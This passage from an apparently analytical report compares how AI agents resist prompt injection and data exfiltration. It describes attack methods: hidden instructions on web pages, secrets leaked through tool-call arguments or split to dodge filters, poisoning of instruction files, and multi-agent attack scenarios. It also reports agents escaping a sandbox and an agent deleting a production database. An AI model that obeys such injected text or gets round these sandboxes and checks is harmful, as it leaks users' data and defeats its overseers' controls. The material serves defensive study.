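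The link filter and the image policy were ordinary code, so both were enforced boundaries. Both worked as written. The filter removed the link notation it was written to match, and the policy blocked sites that were not on its list, but data leaked through cases that neither rule covered.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public advisory on 11 June, so customers had nothing to install. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, lists no known exploitation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, worked from public documents and did not reproduce the attack. They report that Copilot now removes embedded images and links in the second notation from incoming outside content, and that Microsoft added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some cases. They mention no change to the Teams service. In July, Microsoft (2025) said it blocks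 known exfiltration methods deterministically. Cyber Security News identifies those methods as injected images and malicious links.

Microsoft scored EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. They disagree partly on "scope", which records whether a flaw reaches beyond the security authority of the faulty component. Microsoft marked scope as changed and the database marked it as unchanged, so the official records differ on whether EchoLeak crossed a security boundary.

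### Why checks on the answer miss leaks

A careful victim of EchoLeak might have noticed a broken image, but in *Silent Egress*, a February 2026 experiment at eBay, the agent's answer usually showed no sign of the leak.

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) built an agent around Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and placed a secret such as an access key in its context. The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The harness automatically fetched the page and added its text to the context, including parts a reader would not normally see. The page contained a hostile instruction to disclose the secret, either whole or in four pieces. This instruction was in the title, description, body or link text, and the agent reached the page either directly or through redirects. Each of the 16 combinations ran 30 times.

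At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%), compared with none in 120 runs with harmless pages. The final answer remained harmless in 95% of the successful attacks.

A check on the final message to the user (the last action, $a_t$, in the notation of the agent loop) misses the leak. The secret left in an earlier action, in the arguments of a tool call, and the model then wrote an ordinary summary. Lan and colleagues detected the leaks by recording what arrived at the attacker's server.

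Splitting the secret made individual requests harder to spot. Some of the secret appeared in the first request in 96.7% of runs when it was sent whole, and in 26.3% when the instruction was to send it in pieces. The figure for the first three requests is lower still, at 15.8%, which is impossible under the paper's definition because any run that leaks in its first request also leaks in its first three. Lan and colleagues also do not report how often all four pieces arrived, so the results do not establish how well splitting works.

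They then tested defences in a setting where the undefended agent always leaked, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Model attempted a request | Request got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Delimiters around web content | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| List of allowed destinations | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
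| Keyword filter | 23.3% | 0% |
| Entropy filter | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed destinations worked even though the model followed the injection every time, as an enforced boundary should. But the test was easy, because Lan and colleagues deliberately chose an attacker's domain that was clearly not on the list.

The last two rows are harder to trust. Both filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they should not change how often the model tries to send out private data. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids suspicious strings while monitoring is active, but they describe no way for the model to know about the monitoring.

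The entropy filter also has a gap that follows from its formula. It blocks a value of more than 10 characters if the entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

exceeds 4, where $p_i$ is the share of the value made up of character $i$. A value of $n$ characters can have an entropy of at most $\log_2 n$, and $\log_2 16 = 4$. No piece of 16 characters or fewer can trigger the filter, however random it is.

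The 88% figure is a poor estimate for current products because the model was small, the system prompt did little more than explain the tool format, and the secret was already in the context. The answer checks failed for a reason that does not depend on these conditions.

### Two rules for combining capabilities

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) advises users never to combine in one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can make an agent with all three steal the private data, and removing any one prevents this. Willison observes that vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route out for the data, but they can't do that for users who combine tools from different makers.

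Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Within a session, an agent working without supervision may have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should require a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta intends the rule to apply until models can reliably detect and refuse injections.

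The errand with Bob's contract needs every property on both lists. A mailbox alone supplies two of them, since it holds confidential letters and anyone can write to it. Willison's rule forbids the errand as it stands, even with approval. Meta's rule permits it with supervision, or after a redesign that removes one property.

| Redesign | Sending Bob the lease | Other work lost | Harm that remains |
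|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail only from trusted senders (removes A) | Works if Bob is one of them | Replies to new customers | A thief who controls Bob's account; the agent's own mistakes |
| No mailbox or company files (removes B) | Impossible | Anything that uses the company's records | Spam or fraud in the company's name |
| Send or change nothing without approval (removes C) | Works once the user approves | Tasks that run unattended | False answers; careless approvals |

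Meta also counts sending only to trusted recipients as a way of removing C, which is what the harness check on approved contacts does in the earlier example. This suits the errand best because the assistant can send Bob the lease without a confirmation. But the check would also let the assistant send Bob the payroll folder. Confidentiality labels would determine whether Bob may receive a particular file.

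Suppose the outsider's email asks the assistant to delete the Legal folder. An assistant that can read mail and edit files but cannot communicate externally satisfies Willison's rule, yet it could still delete the folder. The rule doesn't cover this case because Willison designed it to prevent theft. Meta's rule handles the case better because deleting a file counts as changing state, which gives the assistant all three properties.

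The protection offered by Meta's Rule of Two depends on what a company classes as sensitive. Meta's diagram, as described in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels every pair of properties "Safe". Yet an agent that processes untrusted input (A) and can change state or communicate externally (C) could delete everything in a shared folder that nobody had classed as sensitive. Meta qualifies the diagram in its text, where it excludes agent mistakes, excessive privileges and misinformation from what the rule covers and warns that a user may confirm a request blindly.

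Memory can make a per-session count of properties wrong. Meta restarts the count when a new session begins with a fresh context, but a Trojan Hippo email takes effect in a later session. That session has property A if the harness loads a memory derived from the email, so the count is correct only if the harness has recorded where its memories came from.

The properties can also change during a session. Meta gives the example of an agent that first browses the web without access to internal systems, then permanently loses the ability to communicate and gains access to those systems. The office assistant could use this approach to research rents online and then compare them with the lease, but it could not email Bob the result without approval.

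### Why an allowed service can still leak

A list of allowed destinations is the usual way to narrow an exit without closing it. Before each request, code compares the destination with the list and refuses anything else. If $D$ is the list, the check for a destination $d$ is

$$d \in D.$$

Confidentiality requires something different. Let $R(d)$ be everyone who can read what arrives at $d$, including anyone to whom $d$ forwards it, and let $P(x)$ be everyone who may have the data $x$. Sending $x$ to $d$ is safe only if

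$$R(d) \subseteq P(x).$$

The list does not specify $R(d)$. In EchoLeak, the list allowed a Teams service that forwarded the data to the attacker. An earlier version of the attack used SharePoint, where companies host internal sites. Microsoft's list allowed every SharePoint address, including sites that an attacker had set up. That version required the victim to accept an invitation, so Aim Labs kept looking until it found the Teams service.

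Microsoft had the same kind of problem a year later with SearchLeak, in which researchers at Varonis stole mail and files after the victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft site (The Hacker News, *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*, 2026). According to OffSeq's *New attack turned Microsoft 365 Copilot into 1-click data theft tool*, the browser loaded an image before Copilot had finished cleaning the answer, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Bing was already on the list of image sources that Ravia published in 2025. In *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft rates the flaw critical and says it has fully mitigated it.

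A service can leak data without forwarding it if outsiders can read the data there directly. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have prevented the leak of private repositories through a public pull request, because the repositories and the pull request are on the same site. Lan and colleagues add that attackers can take over a legitimate site or use one that redirects visitors elsewhere.

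A company can reduce these risks by listing the exact addresses the agent may visit and leaving out services that fetch or publish content for strangers. But an agent doing research needs sites nobody can list in advance. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that users learn to ignore them, according to Stan Ventures' account of OpenAI's reasoning.

### What OpenAI restricted in 2026

In January 2026, OpenAI described Safe Url, which checks the whole address instead of just the site. Its agents automatically load only addresses that a separate web index has already found publicly. If an address has private data added to the end, such as the rent from a user's lease, it won't be in the index, so the agent has to avoid it or ask the user.

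Data can still leak, but more slowly. An attacker can publish $N$ pages, wait for them to enter the index, and assign each a meaning. The agent's choice of page then leaks up to $\log_2 N$ bits per visit. With 64 pages, one for each possible character, a 20-character key takes 20 visits. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests blocking repeat visits within a session, which would make this harder but still allow limited leaks.

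According to OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection*, when Safe Url detects that a request would pass information from the conversation to a third party, the product either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. Showing the information gives the user a chance to notice private data in the request, which a confirmation dialog with only the tool's name does not.

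Lockdown Mode, an optional setting in ChatGPT, goes further. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and in June OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts. Lockdown Mode limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Deep Research, agent mode and file downloads, and ChatGPT may stop showing images in its answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed the setting.

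According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting does not stop prompt injections from reaching the model or distorting an answer, and it does not guarantee that nothing leaks. In managed workspaces, administrators still choose which connected apps work. OpenAI advises them not to enable write actions, even in trusted apps, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the result. By that standard, an administrator should not let the office assistant email arbitrary addresses.

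Lockdown Mode does not affect network access in Codex, which has a separate internet setting with a list of allowed domains and request types. OpenAI labels that setting "Elevated Risk".

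## Which boundaries do current agent frameworks enforce?

Codex's internet setting is one of several limits that coding agents place on the commands they run. Agents need these limits because a model that can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) can do almost anything the user's account can. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) reports that five of eleven harnesses shipped without a sandbox, based on their source code as of July 2026. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) lists execution isolation among the features on which its 13 open-source agents converge, but many of those agents exist mainly to run benchmarks, where nobody's personal files are at risk.

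### Operating-system sandboxes

A program can open a file or a network connection only through a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A sandbox makes the kernel reject some of these requests.

Bubblewrap, which Codex and Claude Code both use on Linux, starts a program with a private view of the system. The harness sets which folders appear in that view and whether the program can write to them, and it can also block network access. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, leaves the view unchanged and checks each file access against a set of rules. Seatbelt does much the same on macOS, using a profile that the harness supplies.

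The kernel applies these limits to a command and every process it starts, whether or not anyone has understood what the command does. If the agent runs a build script that launches an unexpected program, that program still cannot write outside the permitted folders.

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex lets commands write to the current project and temporary folders, and blocks network access. Claude Code's sandbox limits writing similarly, but Anthropic notes that by default commands can read nearly every file on the computer, including those that hold credentials.

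Anthropic argues that file limits and network limits each fail without the other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's private keys. If it had unrestricted file access instead, it could alter a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and reach the network that way. Both products therefore stop sandboxed commands from changing certain harness settings, even in folders they can otherwise write to. A command that could edit those settings could grant itself permissions.

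An operating system kernel can identify the process requesting a file, but not the purpose of the request. In *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, Roy (2026) runs a coding agent on a fluid-flow simulation program with some confidential source files. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever enters its context leaves the machine. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, so both reads come from the same user account in the same container. None of the enforced controls in Roy's harness could allow the compiler's read while blocking the agent's. A Linux security module could, but only an administrator of the host machine can install the necessary policy.

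A sandbox also covers only what the harness starts inside it, which in Claude Code means shell commands. The built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers, and hooks (scripts that the harness runs at fixed points) all run outside it. Blocking a file for sandboxed commands does not block it for the file-reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. The office assistant's mail tool would also run outside such a sandbox, so the sandbox could not keep the lease from reaching the outsider.

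Claude Code sometimes runs commands outside its sandbox. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. Depending on the mode, the user or a separate classifier model must approve this, or the command runs without approval. If the user has already saved a rule allowing the command, that rule also covers the second attempt. If the sandbox cannot start because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. Administrators can change both behaviours, but by default the operating system enforces the sandbox's limits only while the harness keeps the sandbox on.

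### Containers and small virtual machines

A container gives a program its own files and a private view of the system, using kernel features like those Bubblewrap uses. Anthropic says a container can enclose the whole Claude Code process, including the file tools, local MCP servers and hooks that the built-in sandbox leaves out. The user decides which of the real machine's folders to mount, or make available inside the container.

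Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and a microVM is a virtual machine stripped down to a minimal system. Cloud providers use microVMs to run untrusted code. Prasakis (2026) built a microVM sandbox for coding agents on the Mac and explains in *SideKernel* that an attacker inside it would have to break through the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host. He considers containers weaker than microVMs but leaves open how Seatbelt compares with either.

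Neither design protects what the user puts inside it. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including Codex's own credentials. Roy listed 15 ways the contents of confidential files could reach his agent. The container blocked none of them, because the compiler needed those files to be in the mounted project.

A container doesn't restrict what an agent can do on remote services either. If the agent has a token for the user's mailbox, the mail server will accept its calls as it would from anywhere else.

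Isolation can also fail outright. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested used a chain of vulnerabilities to escape their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Prasakis cites the incident to show how hard it is to contain powerful agents.

### Network proxies

A coding agent cannot download the libraries a project needs when the network is off, so harnesses also offer a proxy, a program that a command's connections must pass through. In Claude Code on Linux, a sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy checks each connection's hostname against lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and in the ordinary mode the user decides whether to allow each new host.

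The proxy identifies the host from a name that the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts that are not on the list. By default the proxy does not decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish downloading a library from uploading the user's source code. Users who need a stronger guarantee can run their own proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic.

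Codex has one switch for the network and another for the proxy. Let $n$ be true if commands may use the network, let $p$ be true if the proxy is on, and let $D$ be the set of hosts that the domain rules permit. A command can reach a public host $d$ if

$$n \land (\lnot p \lor d \in D),$$

where $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". Both switches are off by default, so commands reach nothing. A user who turns on only the proxy changes nothing. One who turns on only the network gives commands unrestricted access, which is an easy mistake to make for someone who has already written the domain rules.

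A proxy can also keep credentials away from commands. Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token, and the proxy swaps in the real token when the command sends a request to an approved host. If a hijacked command leaks the placeholder, whoever receives it can't use it. To make the swap, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, an option that Anthropic still labels experimental.

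Giving an agent a placeholder instead of the real token protects the token, but the agent can still use the token's permissions. In Invariant Labs' GitHub demonstration, the agent could have leaked the same data with a placeholder.

Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, removes environment variables (named values that programs inherit) before each command if their names contain words such as TOKEN or SECRET, or if their values look like GitHub tokens. The command then can't leak credentials from those variables, but it can't use them to log in either. A password stored under an unusual name would probably remain.

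### Permission rules

The harness checks permission rules before it runs a tool. A rule might allow commands that begin with "git status", refuse access to a folder, or require approval before a push. Claude Code's rules also apply to file tools, web tools and MCP servers, which its sandbox does not cover. In Codex, a rule can include examples of commands it should and should not match, and Codex tests the rule against these examples when it loads the rule.

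A permission rule applies to the command as the model wrote it, before it runs. In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) tested eight coding agents and found that a permission checker and the shell can parse the same command differently, so the checker may approve a command whose effects its policy forbids. Li also counted 171 security advisories published between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass such checks. Of these, 113 concerned OpenClaw, which may partly reflect how many researchers were examining it.

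Roy's attempt to protect two paths shows how hard it is to list every dangerous command. Over five weeks, his list grew from 14 rules to 586. Its four revisions added 118, 13, 4 and 0 new command names. The last revision still added 30 rules, because he had blocked 15 commands from the confidential folder but not from the single confidential file. He could not state in the rule language that both needed the same protection.

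The rules blocked 3 of Roy's 15 routes to the file and the sandbox blocked 9, including 2 that the rules also blocked, for a total of 10. Only the rules blocked the harness's own file-reading tool, and only the sandbox blocked seven indirect ways of reading the file from the shell. Neither blocked the other five routes, which used the compiler, a build recipe, the project's version history, an MCP server and a hook. The agent can trigger all of these through operations that the rules already permit.

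These counts describe one configuration, and the routes are not equally likely. Roy based most of the classifications on documentation and how shells work. He had seen only two of the routes refused in practice and deliberately did not run the others against the real files.

Rules also block harmless work. In seven weeks of ordinary use, Roy's harness blocked 64 commands. In 54 of those cases, the model had chained several commands together, and the harness blocked the whole chain because only one of them contained a forbidden term.

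### Human approval

A person approving an action can use knowledge that no rule contains, such as whether the recipient is expecting the document. Harnesses differ in when they require this approval. Gemini CLI has four modes, ranging from a read-only planning mode to one that approves everything, and its default mode prompts the user about each tool call. Codex prompts the user when a command needs to leave the sandbox or use the network. It also does so whenever an MCP tool's annotations mark it as destructive, though a malicious server can omit those annotations.

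Approval is common in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems in April 2026. It found limits on scope (such as permitted folders) in 16, approval of individual actions in 15 and written policies in 14.

Wang and colleagues argue that frequent permission requests wear users down. Asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login module, for example, can produce dozens of prompts. They cite research on web browsers in which users clicked through more than 90% of security warnings without reading them. This suggests that users may also approve agents' requests without reading them, but the figure may not apply to agents, because a warning about a website differs from a request to run a command for a task the user has just set.

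Vendors have tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. Claude Code, for example, has a mode that runs most sandboxed commands without asking. According to Inventive HQ, Anthropic says sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Users probably can't read 100 prompts in a session carefully, but the figure doesn't show whether they read more carefully when there are fewer.

Users can also reduce approval prompts by choosing "always allow". Wang and colleagues object that each choice widens the agent's permissions and nothing later narrows them. They cite an incident in July 2025 in which Replit's agent deleted a production database, and attribute it to a sandbox that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. OpenCode limits this risk by keeping the saved permission narrow. If the user always allows a particular "git commit" command, OpenCode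 will run other commits without asking, but not every git command.

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to have a model answer them. In Codex, the user can send approval requests to a reviewer agent, which receives the planned action and a condensed record of the session. The reviewer refuses actions it rates as critical risks, and allows high-risk ones only if the user has sufficiently authorised them and no rule forbids them. If the review fails or takes too long, the action does not run. The reviewer does not check actions that stay inside the sandbox, because these need no approval.

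The harness enforces the reviewer's verdict, but a model decides that verdict. Wang and colleagues object that text that misled the agent may also mislead the reviewing model. The condensed record may reduce this risk because it omits some of what the agent read. People are also unreliable when tired, so a useful test would give human and model reviewers the same requests.

Wang and colleagues found no production system with intent anchoring, their term for using a model to check each action against the user's request. But by July, Barbaste and colleagues found model reviewers in both Codex and Claude Code. Codex's reviewer comes close to intent anchoring because it takes into account what the user authorised, although it reviews only the actions that would otherwise go to a person. The products may have changed between the two studies, or Wang and colleagues may define intent anchoring more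 strictly.

### Hosted agents and general libraries

A provider that runs the agent on its own machines can remove credentials before the model starts work. In OpenAI's Codex cloud, setup scripts can use the network and the secrets that the user has configured, for instance to install a private library. OpenAI then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which works offline by default.

Because the secret is removed before the second phase, an injected instruction that the agent reads during that phase can't expose it, unless a setup script has left a copy in a file. But the agent also can't do work that requires the secret, such as testing the program against a web service that needs a login. Claude Code's placeholders could allow that test if the requests go through its proxy, but the agent could still misuse the access.

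Other harnesses can keep the model loop on one machine and run the commands on another. OpenHands supports remote workspaces, and Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, can send commands to a container, another computer or a hosted service. A hijacked command then runs on a machine that need not hold the user's personal files or the model's API key. Hermes skips its check for dangerous commands when it uses a container, unless the user has mounted a folder from the host. When it runs commands locally, it has no operating-system isolation and relies on rules. A few of these rules, such as the ban on erasing the whole disk, apply even if the user has turned approvals off.

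Barbaste and colleagues found that none of the eleven harnesses uses a general-purpose library for building agents. Even Gemini CLI uses neither of Google's own libraries. A developer who starts from a library such as Google's Agent Development Kit or Microsoft Agent Framework therefore does not get the harnesses' sandboxes and protected folders, and has to decide how to confine each tool she adds. She can reuse some of their components. Anthropic has open-sourced the sandbox software behind Claude Code, and Pi, a deliberately minimal coding agent, offers it as an optional extension.

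### Five coding agents compared

The table compares three agents that have a sandbox with two that do not. Entries that depend on the sandbox apply only while it is on.

| | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI | OpenCode | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and date | OpenAI, June 2026; reading of files, and memory, from Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026; memory from Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 | Barbaste and colleagues, July 2026 |
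| Files | Sandbox limits writing to the project and temporary folders | Sandbox limits writing in much the same way | Sandbox policy for each mode sets readable and writable paths | No system limit; asks before leaving the project | No limit |
| Network | Off for commands | Sandbox allows approved hosts only | Sandbox policy for each mode sets reachable hosts | No system limit | No limit |
| Credentials | On Linux, commands can read the rest of the disk; the cloud version removes secrets first | Readable unless the user blocks or masks them | Removes likely credentials from environment variables | Asks before reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords | No limit |
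| The agent's own configuration | Sandbox makes `.codex` and `.agents` read-only in the project | Sandbox protects settings, skills and hooks | Trust in the folder affects what loads | No system limit | Project extensions and skills load only if the user trusts the folder |
| Memory and instruction files | A sub-agent writes memories; `AGENTS.md` loads automatically | The model keeps notes on each project; `CLAUDE.md` loads automatically | The model edits its own notes and `GEMINI.md` | `AGENTS.md` loads automatically | No lasting memory; instruction files load even from untrusted folders |
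| Protection on by default | Yes | Sandbox off | Approval prompts on; sandbox not stated | Allows most actions inside the project | No check on tool calls |

Barbaste and colleagues worked from a circulated snapshot of Claude Code's source, so Anthropic's documentation is the better guide where both cover the same point.

The sources disagree on several details. OpenAI's June 2026 documentation describes Bubblewrap used with seccomp, which filters requests to the kernel. In July, Barbaste and colleagues found Landlock only as a fallback, but in November Li listed it alongside Bubblewrap. All three sources describe an operating-system sandbox, so the difference is probably small for users. Li lists permission rules but no sandbox for Gemini CLI, perhaps because users have to turn the sandbox on themselves.

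The disagreement about OpenCode matters more. Barbaste and colleagues reported in July that OpenCode rejects all requests for approval when it runs unattended, whereas Li reported in November that it allows them. The two studies examined different versions, and perhaps different modes. A company that relied on OpenCode to reject these requests would have to check after each update that it still does.

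Claude Code has also changed who can loosen its sandbox. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could let Claude Code try to run commands outside the sandbox even if the user had turned this off. That file comes with the project, so a stranger may have written it. In the current version, the user's choice takes priority.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. In Prasakis's informal survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 respondents who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own network and university, so the figure is only a rough indication.

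Pi's developers deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing in their documentation that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary." Claude Code's sandbox could be misunderstood this way, because it stops commands from reading a blocked file but doesn't stop the file-reading tool from doing so. Still, it stopped seven of Roy's routes that the permission rules missed, and a Pi user who installs no extension has neither a sandbox nor permission rules.

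### What reaches the model without an enforced limit

The operating system can confine an agent's commands, but it doesn't control how the contents of a permitted file affect the model. Suppose a coding agent reads a bug report that contains a hostile sentence and copies that sentence into `AGENTS.md`, the project's file of standing guidance. The write stays inside the project, and OpenAI doesn't list `AGENTS.md` as a protected path, so Codex's sandbox allows it. In the next session, the harness loads the sentence as project guidance, although it came from a bug report and no command broke a rule.

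Anthropic's list of paths that the sandbox protects does not include `CLAUDE.md`. Making such instruction files read-only would prevent the agent from altering them, but it would also block notes users want, such as a record that the project's tests need a new command. OpenAI advises users to review the agent's changes as they would a colleague's. That would reveal an altered `AGENTS.md`, but not memories that the harness stores outside the project.

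Harnesses control writes to memory in different ways. In Codex, one step extracts memories from past sessions and removes secrets. A sub-agent then merges the results into the stored files without network access. It therefore cannot send data out, but a hostile sentence from an old session can still end up in the merged files.

Gemini CLI is the only one of the eleven in which proposed additions wait for review. A sub-agent searches finished sessions for reusable skills and puts its proposals in an inbox, where the user can accept them. However, the main model can edit `GEMINI.md` and its private notes with its ordinary editing tools, without going through the inbox.

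Hermes scans instruction files and new memories for known injection patterns and refuses to load an instruction file that matches. It also limits its two memory files to 2,200 and 1,375 characters. The code enforces both measures, but the scan detects only patterns its developers anticipated. The size limit is unlikely to stop an attack, since Das and colleagues found that instructions compressed to 80 characters still worked against one kind of memory.

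OpenHands uses an advisory boundary, placing markers around project text to tell the model that the text is untrusted. According to Pi's documentation, the agent cannot be protected from injection through instruction files.

The rules a company writes in files such as `AGENTS.md` are advisory. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 production systems they examined let users label data by how far they trust its source. Without such a label, the harness has no basis for treating a stranger's sentence in `AGENTS.md` differently from the user's own.

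## How well do the boundaries hold when they are tested?

Documentation and source code show which limits an agent should enforce, but testing whether those limits work requires attacking a running agent. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw and three related agents and recorded what happened on the machine. They left out coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code, whose makers control tools and permissions more tightly, so the results don't directly apply to those products.

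### OpenClaw and its relatives

OpenClaw runs continuously on the user's own computer. People talk to it through chat services such as Telegram, and a component called the gateway checks who is allowed to. It can start tasks on a schedule, install skills and change its own code. The project began in November 2025. By May 2026, more than 360,000 GitHub accounts had starred it, it had more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities, five of them critical, and hundreds of malicious skills were circulating.

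IronClaw is a security-first rewrite of the same idea. It runs many of its tools in small sandboxes and lets them reach only listed web addresses. Nanobot is deliberately small, with a core loop of under 6,000 lines that a person can read through. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs an unmodified OpenClaw inside a container, filters network traffic, and stores credentials where the agent cannot read them directly.

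### The comparison with operating systems

Pirch and colleagues compare such an agent to an operating system, with the model as an untrusted user and the harness as the kernel. Tools correspond to system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. Skills correspond to programs, the context to working memory, and stored files to the disk.

An operating system doesn't depend on its users being careful. If someone tricks a user into running a malicious program, the kernel still stops that program from reading another user's private files. Pirch and colleagues want a harness to enforce its rules in the same way, even when an attacker fully controls what the model outputs.

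The four agents lack two protections that operating systems provide. An operating system gives each program its own memory and lets programs exchange data only through explicit channels. In all four agents, every tool's output goes into one shared context, where it can influence the next tool call. An operating system's kernel also runs with more privilege than the programs it controls, whereas these agents check file access with the same privilege they use to process incoming messages. An attacker who takes over the message processing may therefore be able to change the checks too.

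If the model is the "user", everyone who writes to the agent acts through a single account, a consequence of the comparison that Pirch and colleagues leave implicit. On a shared computer, by contrast, each person has their own account, and the kernel can identify which account a request came from.

### How the tests worked

The team installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a snapshot of the clean installation before every run, so nothing left by one attack could affect the next. They used the recommended default settings where they could, since most people use those. They turned on the sandbox in Nanobot, which is off by default, because Nanobot's instructions recommend it. All four agents used the same open model, Qwen3.5 122B.

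A monitor in the operating system's kernel recorded events such as file writes and network connections, including those from any process or container the agent started. It reported each event as it happened, because an agent might undo a change a few steps later and a final check of the machine would then miss the breach.

A tool's own report is even weaker evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a medical benchmark in which a tool returns a success message for a write that no code performs. The grader scores that message without checking the record.

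Pirch and colleagues wrote 16 attack scenarios in five groups. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in at least one of up to three trials. In 11 scenarios the attacker is a "peer", someone who can already message the agent through its chat channel. In the other five, the attacker uses a malicious skill. Both kinds of attacker have more access than the outsider in the office example, who can only send mail.

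| Group | Scenarios | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface: running planted commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation: between users, between skills, and around memory | 5 | 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing: the host, credentials and the agent's own files | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Filtering: outgoing messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
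| Logging and audit | 2 | 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 |

Where the table gives a second number, some scenarios did not apply, usually because the agent lacked the feature under attack. Seven attacks succeeded against each of IronClaw, which was built for security, and Nanobot, which was built to be small, but only 12 scenarios applied to IronClaw. Attacks therefore succeeded in 58% of applicable scenarios for IronClaw and 47% for Nanobot. However, leaving out a dangerous feature can fairly be counted as a defence too, and these percentages do not reflect it.

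### Why the host was safer than the other users

Sandboxing blocked most attacks. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, was compromised in all five sandboxing scenarios, while the other three agents were compromised in 2 of 15 combined. One attack got IronClaw to change its own configuration, and the other extracted NemoClaw's system prompt. Pirch and colleagues attribute both to minor mistakes in otherwise working sandboxes.

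The agents did much worse at isolation. The same three agents failed 11 of the 13 applicable scenarios, and all four let one user read what another had told the agent in confidence. Suppose a payroll manager mentions a salary to an office assistant shared by the company's staff, and a colleague asks for the figure in another chat. The harness keeps both conversations in files that the agent can read, and nothing below the model checks who is asking.

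A sandbox can't fix this, because it separates the agent from the host, and the other user's conversation is already on the agent's side of that boundary. In the clearest example, NemoClaw blocked four attacks on the host that succeeded against plain OpenClaw, but it failed all five isolation scenarios, as OpenClaw did.

All four agents also sent unauthorised messages. A peer could make an agent write to a third person, contrary to the designs' assumption that an agent only answers people who contact it. NemoClaw's network filter stopped the agent from fetching an arbitrary web page but not from sending the message, presumably because the chat service has to be an allowed destination. EchoLeak exploited a similar gap.

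Whether this last result is a flaw depends on what the agent is for. An office assistant that can't write to Bob until he writes first isn't much use. In the totals, an unwanted message has the same weight as an attack that rewrites the agent's own code, so they are a poor measure of how much damage each agent allows.

### The same attacks with other models

Pirch and colleagues repeated the scenarios on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three more models. The table also includes separate counts for the four sandboxing scenarios that IronClaw had blocked: changing the agent's code, extracting its system prompt, reading its environment variables and collecting stored credentials.

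| Model | OpenClaw, all 16 | OpenClaw, those four | IronClaw, 12 applicable | IronClaw, those four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B | 16 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 3 | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The four attack scenarios show the difference between enforced and advisory boundaries. On IronClaw, the attacks failed with every model. On OpenClaw, which has no sandbox to stop them, the number that succeeded ranged from none to all four, depending on the model. All four failed on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, but a user could lose that protection by switching to a cheaper model.

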